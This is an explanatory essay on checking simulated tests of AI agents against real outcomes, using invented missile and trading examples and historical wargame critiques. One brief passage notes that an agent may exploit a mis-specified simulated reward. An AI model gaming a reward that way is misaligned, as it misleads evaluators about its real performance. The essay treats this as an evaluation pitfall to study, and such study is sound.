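# Checking simulated tests of AI agents against real outcomes

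## What a simulated test measures and what it is taken to show

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as querying a database, writing to a customer, steering a robot arm or giving orders to a fleet. In a simulated test, the agent acts inside a simulator, which is a program, model or set of rules that stands in for the world and returns a result for each action. Evaluators score the agent on how the episode turns out. Outside the simulator, companies use these scores to choose between agents, and regulators also have an interest in test results. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk.

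The main kinds of simulator differ in what they imitate. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players or programs make decisions and rules or referees determine the results. A cyber range is an isolated practice network for testing attack and defence. An artificial customer is usually a second language model told to play a shopper or caller whom the agent under test must serve. A robot simulator computes how objects move and collide, so that a control program can drive a virtual robot before it drives a real one. A simulated counterpart is any opponent, customer or other actor that the simulator plays.

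Researchers usually test agents in simulation to save money and time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that interaction with real people at the scale of an evaluation is expensive and slow. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the robotics company Figure gathered what the company described as years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours. Simulators also let researchers repeat a test, giving every agent the same starting state and changing one component at a time. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can explore safely in simulation where real side effects would be unacceptable. Some tasks can hardly be tested any other way, because a real test would require starting a war or attacking a working hospital network.

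The savings carry a risk that military testers described long before language models. The US Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), a guide to checking simulations, expected simulated tests to increasingly supplement live firing. It warned that a design flaw could then stay hidden for years if the simulation's designer had not anticipated the conditions that bring it out. One of its cautionary cases is the Mark 14 torpedo, which the US Navy last tested with live fire in 1926 and gave a new exploder in 1934. The Navy entered the Second World War with three serious flaws in the torpedo's design and corrected them only midway through the war. It went wrong because it had almost no real outcomes to go on, not because a simulator misled it. A simulated test also lacks real outcomes, meaning what happened when an agent or a comparable actor did the task in the world.

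### One run, step by step

Suppose a shop wants to test an AI agent for customer service. The test starts with a small database of orders, the text of the returns policy, and a simulated customer. Instructions hidden from the agent tell the customer to demand a cash refund for a kettle and to accept store credit after one refusal. The kettle is forty days old, and the policy allows cash refunds for only thirty days. The agent asks for the order number and looks up the order. It then declines the refund and offers credit, which it enters in the database when the customer accepts. A scoring program compares the database with the one a competent clerk would have produced and records a pass because the two match. If the agent passes 720 of 1,000 such tasks, its score is 72 per cent.

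Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulators that work in text, write each step of such a run as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state visible to the agent at step $t$ (the conversation and the records so far), $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the simulator, which predicts the next state from $s_t$ and $a_t$. The hat marks that state as a prediction. The simulator generates everything the agent encounters after the opening, so an error at one step can carry over into all later steps.

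How accurate the prediction can be depends heavily on what $\mathcal{M}$ has to imitate. Programming languages and Go have exact rules, and skills learned in simulation tend to carry over. Robots are a mixed case. Understanding AI reports that Figure's robot walked in the real world with no changes to what it had learned in simulation, while a robot that learns to hammer a nail in simulation may well fail with a real hammer. Hammering is harder to simulate because the hammer shifts in the hand, whereas the floor stays still, and a small error in the simulated friction can reward a technique that does not work. People are harder still to simulate, and two of the four kinds of simulator above, the wargame and the artificial customer, have to do so.

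The kettle run shows how such an error might arise. A real customer with little time might have hung up after the first refusal, or asked the bank to reverse the payment. The simulator contains no bank and no limit on the customer's patience. Both are omitted constraints, meaning limits of supply, money, time, law or attention that apply in the real world but are missing from the simulator. In a wargame, the missing limit might be the opponent's stock of ammunition.

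### Three claims that one score can carry

The most modest claim the 72 per cent can support is that the agent did well in this simulator. To support it, evaluators need enough runs and a scoring program that grades correctly. With 1,000 independent tasks, chance accounts for about three percentage points either way. Evaluators should check the grading separately. *AI Agent Systems* warns that designers can mis-specify a simulated reward, and an agent may then exploit the mistake to collect it.

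A ranking claim is the stronger claim that agent A is better than agent B. If B passed 650 of the same 1,000 tasks, the seven-point gap is more than chance would easily produce, so A is the better agent in this simulator. But the shop wants to know which agent would do better with its real customers. For that, it needs evidence that whatever the simulator gets wrong does not hurt A's real performance much more than B's. If it does, the result may be a rank reversal, in which A scores higher in the simulator but B does better with real customers.

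The boldest claim is that the agent will succeed with about 72 per cent of real customers. More runs in the simulator don't support this claim, because they reduce the error due to chance but not the simulator's own errors. Even a million runs would give a very precise success rate for simulated customers rather than real ones.

Salaudeen and colleagues take the general rule behind this ordering from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational tests. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Little more evidence is needed to claim that the system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much more is needed to claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They also object to discarding a test because it fails to support the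 broader claim, since it may still support a narrower one. By the same reasoning, a simulator that is useless for predicting success rates could still be good enough for ranking.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Engineers have separate words for the different ways of checking a simulator, which can be explained with an example from the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). Someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower is 60 metres high. The model includes only gravity, so a fall from height $h$ takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds. Suppose the acceleration due to gravity, $g$, is known only to lie between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The answer for 100 metres could then be anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds.

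*Verification* is checking that the simulator does what its designers specified. For the ball, this means comparing the program's drop times with those given by the formula. *Calibration* is adjusting a simulator, or the scores it gives, using data on real outcomes. The experimenters time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and use the times to narrow the range for $g$. *Validation* is checking that the simulator matches the world closely enough for a stated use. The experimenters predict the time for 60 metres, a height they left out of the calibration, and then drop the ball. The prediction agrees well with the measurement, but the council still considers it hard to formally quantify how far to trust the prediction for 100 metres, where there are no measurements.

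The Pentagon's 2001 guide describes verification as the question "Did I build the thing right?" and validation as "Did I build the right thing?" The kettle simulator could run exactly to specification even if its simulated customers behaved unlike any real customers. A validated simulator still needs verification, because testers can never try every situation and a bug may affect one they did not try. The National Research Council observes that a single bug can make even the best model's results worthless.

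The phrase "for a stated use" matters in the definition of validation because different uses require a simulation to be accurate in different ways. The same guide compares two uses of a simulated tank. In a training exercise that mixes simulated tanks with live ones, the simulated tank must look right, or the trainees will tell them apart. In a study that compares weapons, its appearance hardly matters, but the losses must be accurate. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Department of Defense's current instruction on the subject, ties validation to a "specific intended use" and requires a separate official approval, called accreditation, for each use. It also gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a simulation represents non-US forces accurately, so the people who build a simulated opponent cannot certify it themselves.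 The National Research Council says that the term "validated model" makes no sense on its own. A proper statement specifies the quantity that the model predicts, the accuracy, and the conditions under which both hold. For example, a shop simulator might predict well whether an agent applies the returns policy but predict badly how many customers give up halfway.

### The discrepancy

All of this fits in one line:

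$$\text{real result} = \text{simulated result} + \text{discrepancy}$$

The discrepancy is the real result minus the simulated result for the same agent and task, or for the same set of tasks if the result is a rate. If the agent that scored 72 per cent in the simulator succeeds with 42 per cent of real customers, the discrepancy is minus 30 points. Statisticians define discrepancy in almost the same way for computer models of physical systems. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, a page in the documentation of a statistical software package, defines it as $d = y - f(x^+)$, where $y$ is the real value and $f(x^+)$ is the simulator's output at its best possible settings. This definition is stricter because it counts only the difference that remains after tuning the simulator's inputs.

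The most direct way to measure a discrepancy is a paired trial, which runs the same task in the simulator and in the real world under matched conditions. For example, in *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a camera to record 42 brief failures of real lights in trials that had passed in simulation.

Discrepancies have many causes, and *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) names simplification as a major one. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* distinguishes features that are too complicated to include from those that modellers do not know they should include. For agents that work on screens, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists user behaviour, system delays and changing interfaces as things that designers often model poorly. Modellers mostly rely on expert judgement to decide what to leave out. The National Research Council suggests putting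 a missing feature back to see whether the answer changes much, though it concedes that this is not always feasible.

The council calls it a "near tautology" that some discrepancy exists. People disagree over how large it is, whether it is the same for all agents, and whether anyone can learn it.

The reported gap between simulated and real performance ranges from almost none to almost the entire simulated score. Figure's walking robot is near the low end, and an agent in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) is near the high end. That agent learned to control a system of networked devices in simulation and then had to control the real one. It scored between 11 and 12 in simulation, and the paper reports a gap of 11.6. If the gap is the simulated score minus the real score, the agent scored close to zero on the real system.

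Whether the discrepancy is the same for all agents matters because of what happens when one score is subtracted from another. Write $S$ for a simulated result, $R$ for a real one and $d$ for the discrepancy:

$$R_A - R_B = (S_A - S_B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

If A and B both score 30 points lower in reality than in the simulator, they fall from 72 and 65 to 42 and 35, and A still leads by seven. If A loses 30 points and B loses only 10, the real scores are 42 and 55, and the ranking reverses. A simulated ranking can therefore be right even when the scores are far too high, provided the errors are roughly equal across agents. When the agents are close, even small errors can reverse the ranking if they are uneven. The falling balls show how uneven errors arise. A model without air predicts the same drop time for a bowling ball and a basketball. At these speeds, air resistance barely affects the bowling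 ball but noticeably slows the basketball, so leaving it out causes a larger error for the basketball.

Discrepancy is easiest to learn when a simulator is always wrong in the same way. If its predictions are always 10 per cent too low, the National Research Council notes, the analyst can raise them by 10 per cent. Statisticians also have methods for less regular errors, and Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan show that an analysis that ignores discrepancy can be biased and overconfident. The council's study gives a harder case, a softball that nobody has dropped. It lies between the tested balls in size and density but differs from them in other ways, such as surface smoothness, and the council treats the right adjustment for such a ball as an open research question. A new AI agent presents much the same problem, since it may resemble tested agents in some ways and differ from them in others.

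The council describes two extreme attitudes to an imperfect model. One is to use the best model available as if it were reality, and the other is to refuse any model that nobody has proved accurate. The three main views on simulated tests of agents fall between these extremes or close to the stricter one. The first is that nobody should rely on a simulated score until someone has checked it against real outcomes. A more permissive view is that a simulator need only rank agents correctly and screen out the bad ones, even if its success rates are far off. The third view, which is specific to conflict, is that a simulated war or attack can expose an agent's failures but cannot produce a meaningful score.

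## How a missing limit on an opponent changes an agent's score

Whether omitting a real-world limit from a simulation raises or lowers an agent's score depends mostly on whether the limit applies to the agent, its opponent, or their shared environment.

If the limit binds the agent, leaving it out usually makes the score too high, because the agent can do things in the simulator that it could not do in reality. Krievs (2015), in *Integrating Agile Combat Support Within Title 10 Wargames*, a master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, gives the example of a commander who wins a wargame with ten F-35 fighters from a base that can maintain only eight. But some limits protect an agent from its own mistakes, and leaving those out can make the score too low. Suppose a real shop requires a manager to approve large refunds and the simulated shop does not. An agent that grants too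 many large refunds will score lower in the simulator than in the real shop, where the manager would stop some of them.

If a simulation leaves out a limit on the opponent, the agent's score will usually be too low, because the agent faces a stronger enemy than the real one. The missing limit may be on the opponent's supplies or on its skill. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) describes nine wargames in which he led Red, the enemy side, against Blue, the American side. Pentagon observers once asked him how much better his team was than the real enemy would be. He said his team probably was better, because it had fought Blue so often that it understood Blue as well as it understood Red. The score is not always too low, however, because an opponent who is short of missiles may save them for the most important targets, while a simulated opponent with endless missiles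 has no reason to choose its targets well.

Organisers can also make the opposite mistake and give the opponent limits that the real one would not have. Sullivan describes this happening in Millennium Challenge 2002, an American wargame meant to validate a new way of fighting. After Red exposed flaws in Blue's concept, the command running the game reset it with "massive constraints on Red". Such constraints make Blue's result look too good.

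When a simulator leaves out a limit in the surroundings, an agent's score can be too high or too low, depending on which side the agent plays. *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021), by Alex Vershinin, a US Army officer who works on military simulations, discusses how the width of railway track limits Russian supply trains. These trains need a wider track than most of Europe uses. The Baltic states have it, but Poland has only one such line, and no wide track runs from Belarus to Warsaw. A simulator that leaves out this difference lets Russian supply trains run to Warsaw, so an agent commanding the Russian side would score too high and an agent defending Poland too low.

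### Twenty days of missiles

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Red fires missiles at a port for 20 days while an AI agent commands the defence. The result is the number of missiles that hit the port, so lower is better. Red's launchers can fire 20 missiles a day. The simulator gives Red an endless supply, so Red fires 400 missiles whatever the agent does. The real Red starts with 100 missiles and receives 10 more each day from a depot.

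Agent A puts its whole force into shooting down missiles and stops 70 per cent of them. Agent B stops only 50 per cent, because it sends part of its force against the depot and cuts off deliveries from day one. The number of real hits is

$$\text{hits} = (1-p)\times\min(rT,\; S+qT)$$

where $p$ is the share of missiles that the agent stops, $r$ is the number that Red can fire per day, $T$ is the number of days, $S$ is Red's starting stock and $q$ is the number delivered per day. The term $\min(rT, S+qT)$ means that Red fires as many missiles as its launchers can handle or as many as it has, whichever is smaller. The simulator contains only $rT$.

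Against A, the real Red fires 20 missiles a day for ten days, which uses up its stock. After that it fires the 10 that arrive each day, for a total of 300. Against B, Red fires its 100 missiles in five days and has nothing left.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles stopped | 70% | 50% |
| Missiles fired in the simulator | 400 | 400 |
| Hits in the simulator | 120 | 200 |
| Missiles fired in reality | 300 | 100 |
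| Hits in reality | 90 | 50 |

The simplest effect is a shifted score, with the simulator recording too many hits for both agents. If the port can survive up to 100 hits and the evaluators use that as the pass mark, both agents fail in the simulator but pass in the real world. The navy that ordered the test would then turn down two adequate agents.

In the example, the simulator also reverses the agents' ranking. It puts A ahead by 80 hits, but in reality B is ahead by 40. The discrepancy is minus 30 hits for A and minus 150 for B. B's is larger because its plan relies on the limit to Red's supply, which the simulator leaves out. Errors of this kind are largest for the agents that make the best use of the missing limit.

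If the developers also train an agent in this simulator, the omission will steer it towards A's plan, because attacking the depot there means 80 more hits and brings no benefit. In the real world, the same attack leads to 40 fewer hits. The agent learns the wrong plan even though the reward is right, since fewer hits really are better. This differs from cases where designers write the reward wrongly and an agent exploits the mistake. When the missing limit applies to the agent itself, training tends to produce waste instead. An agent with unlimited interceptors has no reason to avoid firing three at every incoming missile, but a real defender who did that might run out within days.

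### The same effect in human planning

People who plan with wargames can draw the wrong lesson in the same way. In 2014 and 2015 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a series of wargames about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Shlapak and Johnson (2016), in *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO*, report that Russian forces could reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia in less than 60 hours. RAND called the findings "unambiguous" and proposed more combat power, with a NATO armoured force of several brigades already on the ground and ready to fight.

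Vershinin accepts that Russia had the combat power to take the Baltic capitals but argues that it did not have the trucks to do it so quickly. He assumes that a truck drives at 45 miles per hour and needs an hour to load and an hour to unload. In a twelve-hour working day, it can make three round trips to a unit 45 miles from the supply dump, two to a unit 90 miles away, or one to a unit 180 miles away. An army with just enough trucks for 45 miles therefore delivers a third less at 90 miles and two-thirds less at 180. Rockets are bulky, which makes the shortage worse. One truck carries one reload for one launcher, and a Russian army of the relevant type has 56 to 90 launchers, so replacing one volley would occupy about half of the general cargo trucks in its supply brigade.

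Vershinin concludes that Russian forces could not advance more than about 90 miles beyond their supply dumps without stopping to resupply. In the Baltic case he expects a pause of two or three days, which would give NATO time to send reinforcements. Accounting for supply also changes the best plan for the defenders. He advises NATO to draw the Russian army deep into NATO territory and attack trucks, railway bridges and pipelines, because a decisive battle at the border would let Russian forces fight close to their depots. His plan resembles agent B's, and it would earn no credit in a wargame where Russian supply never ran short.

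Vershinin's article was a forecast based on rough sums, which he calls "beer math". Russia invaded Ukraine three months later, and some of the people who had designed and run RAND's games compared them with the war. According to Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, supply problems affected the Russian army from very early on, which casts doubt on a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. A separate RAND report partly attributes failure on the battlefield to a failure to carry out even basic supply. But the war doesn't isolate the effect of the missing limit. Gentile and colleagues also found that Russian troops were worse trained and equipped than expected, and that Moscow had not prepared for strong resistance, while the Baltic games assumed more serious preparation. The war therefore supports Vershinin's view that supply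 could limit an advance of this kind, but it can't be used to calculate how many hours to add to the 60.

### Why tuning one number does not help

Suppose the evaluators in the missile example learn that A suffered 90 hits in a real campaign, where the simulator had predicted 120. They could easily fix the mismatch by lowering Red's simulated firing rate from 20 missiles a day to 15. Red then fires 300 missiles in 20 days, and A takes exactly 90 hits in the simulation.

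The tuned simulator gives B a result of 150, when the true figure is 50. It still ranks the wrong agent first, and its advice is arguably worse than before. With a pass mark of 100 hits, the untuned simulator rejected both agents, but the tuned one accepts A and rejects B, the better agent. The tuned simulator also looks more trustworthy, because it now agrees with a real campaign.

No other firing rate gives the right result for both A and B. A rate of 5 a day gives the correct 50 hits for B but only 30 for A, instead of 90. Even at 15 a day, A's result is right only at the end. After ten days, the tuned simulator shows 45 hits against A, but the real Red has scored 60 because it fires fast while its stock lasts.

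The simulator needs a way for the agent's actions to affect Red's supply. The modellers would have to add a stock of missiles, a daily delivery, and a rule that a successful attack on the depot stops the deliveries. Formal calibration can do much more than adjust a single number, but data from A's campaign alone would not show what happens when the deliveries stop, because A never attacked the depot.

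Adding a real limit to only one side can also increase the error. Suppose A has 220 interceptors and uses one for each missile it stops. In the real campaign it stops 210, so it never runs out. If the modellers add this limit to the original simulator but leave Red's missiles unlimited, A faces 400 missiles, stops 220 and suffers 180 hits. The true figure is 90, and the simulator gave 120 before the modellers added the limit. The original error was smaller because A's unlimited interceptors partly offset Red's unlimited missiles.

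A wargame could easily leave out the opponent's limits, because military planners know their own supplies better than the enemy's. Krievs built a model of air operations that tracks Blue's fuel, ammunition, maintenance crews and spare engines. Red cannot shoot back in his scenario, so leaving out Red's supplies does not distort the results. If organisers put the same limits on Blue in a wargame where Red can shoot back, they would have to limit Red as well, or Blue would look weaker than it is.

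### When an omission does no harm

Much of what a simulator leaves out makes no difference. A missing limit does no harm if the opponent would never have reached it during the run. In the missile example, the simulator is exactly right for the first five days. Red has enough missiles to fire 20 a day against either agent, so A takes 30 hits and B takes 50, both in the simulator and in reality. A is therefore the better agent in a five-day war.

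A stays ahead until the end of day eight, when it has 48 hits to B's 50. On day nine A reaches 54, while B is still at 50 because Red ran out of missiles on day five. So the length of the test determines which agent comes first, even in a simulator that models supply perfectly. Evaluators who ran that simulator for one week would prefer A, although B does better in a three-week war.

Real wargames are often about that short. Krievs says the Air Force's Unified Engagement games typically last 4 to 14 days. He judged that logistics operations would be "near zero" in a seven-day scenario, so he simulated 180 days to give shortages time to appear. In the run he plots, Blue's bases completed 90 to 100 per cent of their missions at first and about 85 per cent after day 95. He chose 180 days by assumption and left it to others to find the shortest useful length. *Marine General* (Burgess, 2022)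 quotes Lieutenant General George Smith of the US Marine Corps as saying that the wargames he took part in "don't last long-enough to test logistics", and that forces too often start where they would ideally be, with supplies already piled up around them.

A Japanese study from 1941 shows how much a wargame's result can depend on how much of the war it covers. According to Sullivan, a group of young officials and officers at the Total War Research Institute used research and wargaming to examine a war against the United States and its allies. In August they told the prime minister that Japan might win a few early battles but would then run out of resources in a long war and lose. Japan's leaders ignored the finding. A game that stopped after the early battles would have suggested that Japan would win.

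Even so, leaving out a limit is not always safe in a short test. Vershinin notes that in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, some Russian forces used up their whole basic load of ammunition in 12 hours. Some supplies also run out sooner than others within the same force. Buckland-Coffey, Gerbracht and colleagues (2025), in *Bullets, Bandages, and Fairy Dust*, write that a naval ship can typically operate for 45 to 60 days after taking on supplies and fuel, but that its medical supplies last only 7 to 10 days in a contested area. A two-week game might safely leave out limits on the ship's general stores, but not on its medical supplies. To find out whether an omission matters, a modeller has to compare how much of each kind of supply the force uses with how much it has. The comparison has to cover every agent in the test, since one agent may use supplies far faster than another or, like B, cut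 off the enemy's.

An omission can also leave the ranking correct if it affects every agent's result in the same way. Suppose B leaves the depot alone and still stops 50 per cent of the missiles. The real Red then fires 300 missiles at each agent and scores 90 hits against A and 150 against B, compared with 120 and 200 in the simulator. Both results fall by a quarter, so the order stays the same. However, A still fails in the simulator with 120 hits and passes in reality with 90. The ranking would also no longer be reliable if someone entered an agent that attacks the depot.

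### Why wargames leave out supply

Military planners know that supply decides many wars, but their games often ignore it. Krievs, drawing on earlier studies, reports that the models behind Air Force wargames assumed unlimited ammunition and did not track its use. He gives several reasons, mainly that campaign models and logistics models work at different levels of detail. A campaign model moves whole wings and battalions because its users want quick answers about large decisions, while a logistics model follows individual parts and repairs. His own model produced 140 measures and hundreds of thousands of data points from a scenario with three Blue bases, and he warns that commanders could not use that much data during a game.

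A logistics model also takes too long to set up and run within one of the games' 24-hour cycles. Krievs prefers to run the model before the game starts and give the commanders its results as limits on what they can do. He admits that a model run in advance cannot take account of decisions made during the game. In the missile example, its results might give Red 300 missiles, which, like the tuned firing rate, would be right for A but wrong for B. He therefore also explores a simplified statistical version of the model, built from a few key measures, that could run fast enough to use during play.

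Krievs also writes that organisers thought adding logistics would cost too much and make the models too complex, and that for a long time they did not invite logistics specialists to the games. He thinks a better model would cost far less than underestimating the budget for a war in the Pacific.

Other accounts emphasise more what the organisers want from the event. Dante Williamson, who ran the wargaming branch of the Joint Staff's logistics directorate at the Pentagon, says in *The Elevation of Logistics in Joint Wargaming* that planners often assumed supplies would always be available, which made it easier to concentrate on tactics and strategy. Army exercises also compress logistics to fit the number of training days, according to Levesque, Taylor and Treakle (2019) in *Beyond the CPX-Functional*. They found the Army's logistics simulation so cumbersome that users needed a week of training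 before each exercise, and they say some commanders come away with unrealistic ideas about what supply units can do.

Military slang for this is "fairy dusting", which Buckland-Coffey and colleagues define as accepting unvalidated assumptions, often for convenience or to reach a scripted ending. In one large Marine Corps exercise, the medical battalion estimated injuries realistically, but the organisers set the estimates aside to keep to the schedule and sent the supposed casualties back into the fight. When a senior medical officer warned the planners of another exercise against ignoring medical support, they replied that such problems would "grind our exercise to a halt". The article draws on six interviews, published doctrine and reports on past exercises. The interviewees agreed that people leave out medical support more for lack of time and resources than by deliberate choice.

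Many players also find supply dull. Rocky Mountain Navy's *#Wargame Wednesday* (2022), a hobby blog post, says that nobody wants to play a logistics game and that commercial wargames often simplify or ignore supply. In the 1979 board game *The Campaign for North Africa*, Italian troops need extra water to boil their pasta and may desert if they don't get it. This is the hobby's best-known supply rule, but it was meant as a joke about such rules and, according to the blog, has no basis in fact.

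Practitioners disagree about how far this has changed. Williamson says the annual wargame of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff now makes players deal with blocked supply routes, damaged infrastructure and limited transport. Welch is less optimistic in *Wargames Keep Warning Us About Congested Logistics* (Modern War Institute at West Point, 2026). Drawing on more than a hundred wargames and discussion exercises from the past six years, she finds that games covering several domains of war still often simplify logistics "to preserve tempo" while treating firepower and intelligence in rich detail. Her sample consists of games mainly about logistics, so it can't show how common this is in other games. A planner at a recent game held by Marine Corps Logistics Command said that such a strong focus on logistics "isn't common in most wargames". Both accounts may be accurate, since the chairman's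 game is one of many and gets attention that smaller games don't.

Several of these reasons matter little when the player is an AI agent. An agent does not get bored or have to go home after a week, and it can play through 180 simulated days without taking up officers' time. But evaluators who base a test for agents on an existing wargame's rules also inherit whatever its designers left out for the sake of human players, so they would have to add the supply rules back for both sides.

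### A market that fills every order

The same problem can arise without an enemy. Suppose a firm tests trading agents in a simulated stock market where other traders will buy or sell any number of shares at the quoted price. In a real market, the quoted price holds only for a limited number of shares, and an agent that wants to buy more has to pay a higher price for the rest. Traders call the amount available at each price the depth of the market.

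In another invented example, sellers offer 1,000 shares at each one-cent step from $10.00 upwards. The quoted price then rises by six cents, and buyers will then pay $10.06 for 1,000 shares, $10.05 for the next 1,000, and so on downwards. For simplicity, assume that the price would have risen whether or not the agent bought, and that new offers have replaced the old ones by the time it sells. Agent C buys 10,000 shares before the rise and sells them afterwards. Agent D does the same with 1,000 shares.

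In the simulator, each share earns six cents, so C makes $600 and D makes $60. In the market with limited depth, C pays an average of $10.045 per share and receives an average of $10.015, so it loses $300. D never trades more shares than are available at the best price, so it still makes $60 and now ranks above C.

Leaving out the limit on the other traders makes C's score too high, whereas giving Red endless missiles made the defenders' scores too low. The errors run in opposite directions because Red's missiles hurt the agent, while the other traders provide something the agent needs. For any simulated counterpart, a modeller therefore has to ask whether the missing limit would have reduced harm to the agent or help for it. In the kettle example, the agent needs an impatient customer to stay on the line, so a simulated customer with endless patience makes the agent look better than it is.

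Tuning a single number fails here too. A charge of nine cents per share would lower C's simulated result to the correct loss of $300, but it would also turn D's true profit of $60 into a loss of $30. A flat charge cannot match both results because the real cost per share rises with the size of the order.

A trained agent would also learn the wrong lesson about size. For an order of $n$ thousand shares, the profit in dollars is

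$$\text{simulator: } 60n \qquad\qquad \text{limited depth: } 10n(7-n)$$

In the simulator, a larger order always earns more, so training pushes the agent towards the largest order it can afford. With limited depth, profit peaks at $120 for an order of 3,000 or 4,000 shares, falls to zero at 7,000 and becomes a loss beyond that.

The missing limit is harmless for D only while its orders stay small. If the firm is pleased with D's results and gives it ten times as much money, D may start placing orders of 10,000 shares. It would then lose $300 on each trade, as C did, while the simulator would still show a profit of $600.

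## The view that no simulated score should be relied on until it is checked against outcomes

People who hold the strictest of the three views think nobody should use a simulated score to support a claim about the world until someone has compared the simulator's results with real ones. A decision to deploy an agent, buy a weapon or approve a driverless car rests on such a claim. The firm that gives agent D ten times as much money cannot discover its losses by running the simulator again, and people who hold this view consider its situation typical.

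Proponents argue that when a simulator leaves out a real-world limit, other checks can easily miss it. More runs only repeat the omission, and verification misses it if the specification leaves out the same limit. *Measurement Without Validity* points out that graders who score the same distorted run will agree about the distortion, so consistent grading doesn't reveal the omission either. Experts who inspect the simulator may spot a missing limit, but they often share the assumptions of the people who built it. Real outcomes are subject to every limit, including those nobody thought to model.

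Without outcomes, evaluators have to judge a simulator by whether it seems plausible. *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), explains why that is weak evidence. GAO staff had reviewed more than 900 reports and articles on the models behind American defence planning. They contrasted calculating how far a shell travels with deciding what forces NATO needs. A shell fired at 45 degrees and 412.3 feet per second will, ignoring air resistance, land about $412.3^2/32.2 = 5{,}280$ feet away, or one mile. The formula comes from physics, and firing a gun can test it. There is no accepted formula for the forces NATO needs, and GAO called problems of this kind "squishy". Analysts with the same knowledge could build plausible models of them that led to very different conclusions, and nobody could verify or refute any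 of the models.

In their war models, NATO countries, and even organisations within one country, used values for an army's speed of advance that differed by a factor of three to five. A study by Farrell and Freedman, which GAO cites, warned that the choice between two weapons could reverse when analysts replaced one terrain and scenario with another that was just as likely. If that happens, a buyer cannot choose between the weapons by how plausible the scenarios are.

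### Three warnings about defence models

GAO's main example was a model of a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Units in the model fought less well when they ran short of ammunition, but the model resupplied them every 12 hours without simulating a supply network. Attacking trucks or depots would presumably have gained nothing, just as agent B's plan gains nothing in the missile simulator. The modellers also left out the weather, reasoning that it affects both sides alike. But GAO pointed out that bad weather could slow an attacker and give the defender time to bring up more troops.

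In the same model, a side stopped fighting once its casualties passed a percentage chosen by the user. A small change to one of these percentages could overturn the policy conclusion, and the available data on how real battles end contradicted the rule.

Even so, GAO did not tell the Pentagon to validate such models before using them. It thought validating a model of a whole war would amount to establishing a new scientific law. It wanted modellers to make their assumptions visible and do more historical research and field experiments, and officials to treat the models' results as an aid to their own judgement. The Pentagon replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory.

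Seven years later, GAO (1987) examined simulations of individual weapons, where field tests are at least possible. Its staff drew up 14 factors for judging a simulation's credibility, covering its theory and data, how well it matches the real world, and how its managers document and report the results. They applied these factors to three Army simulations of air defence. ADAGE and Carmonette had been used in studies of the DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun, and COMO III in studies of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile.

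| | ADAGE (campaign part) | Carmonette | COMO III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | DIVAD | DIVAD | Stinger |
| Length of battle | Several days | About 25 minutes | Up to 2 hours |
| Resupply | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Ground battle | Included, with outside data | Included | Left out |

Leaving out resupply may do no harm in a 25-minute battle, but the Army also used COMO III to work out what support the Stinger needed, and for that use the omission would need justifying. The missing ground battle was a clearer fault. The first task of air defence is to protect valuable things on the ground, and COMO III could assess that protection only to a limited extent because it mainly measured losses and weapon use.

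All three simulations were weak on validation. GAO found little evidence that anyone had compared their results with operational tests, historical data or even other models. It recommended that the Secretary of Defense explore requiring a statement about validation with every simulation's results. The department generally accepted the report and agreed with its recommendations. But GAO's *DOD Simulations* page, which tracks those recommendations, lists the one on validation statements as closed and not implemented, and notes that the department was revising all its acquisition guidance. A recommendation to look into fixing the three simulations was also closed without being implemented, and by then the Army no longer used two of them.

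The third warning came from inside the profession. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Pentagon's approach to military models "fatally flawed" in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper that drew on a workshop of scientists who had built and used such models. They wrote that the Pentagon was relying more and more on combat models, including to train commanders, but showed far too little interest in whether the lessons were valid. They also wrote that modellers seldom verified or evaluated their models well, and that people were confused about what the models assumed.

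Such figures could also influence public debate. The Dupuy Institute says that in September 1990 an American magazine reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded in a war with Iraq, and that the media traced the figures to Defense Department models. The actual number was well under a thousand. The administration declined to comment on the estimate, so it is uncertain how much of the error came from a model.

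Davis and Blumenthal agree with the strict view about the problem but not with all of its solution. They doubted that "validation" was the right word, because it suggests a precision that the study of war cannot offer, and they preferred "evaluation". They also opposed a central office for approving models, which they expected to cause "bureaucratic mischief", and thought the office that sponsors a study should judge whether a model suits it. So the texts that best document the problem support a rule that nobody should present an unchecked result as a measurement, which is narrower than requiring validation before any use.

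### What engineers ask for

Engineers make a more practical version of the same demand. Robert Sargent, a simulation specialist at Syracuse University, divides the work into several checks, which the missile example can illustrate. The first is of the conceptual model, which is the theory and assumptions that the modellers settle on before anyone writes a program. A reviewer would ask what determines how many missiles Red fires, and would probably notice that Red's stock is one factor. Next, the modellers verify the program. They also have to check their data, such as the figure of 20 missiles a day. Finally, they compare the simulator's output with real results across the range of conditions in which they intend to use it.

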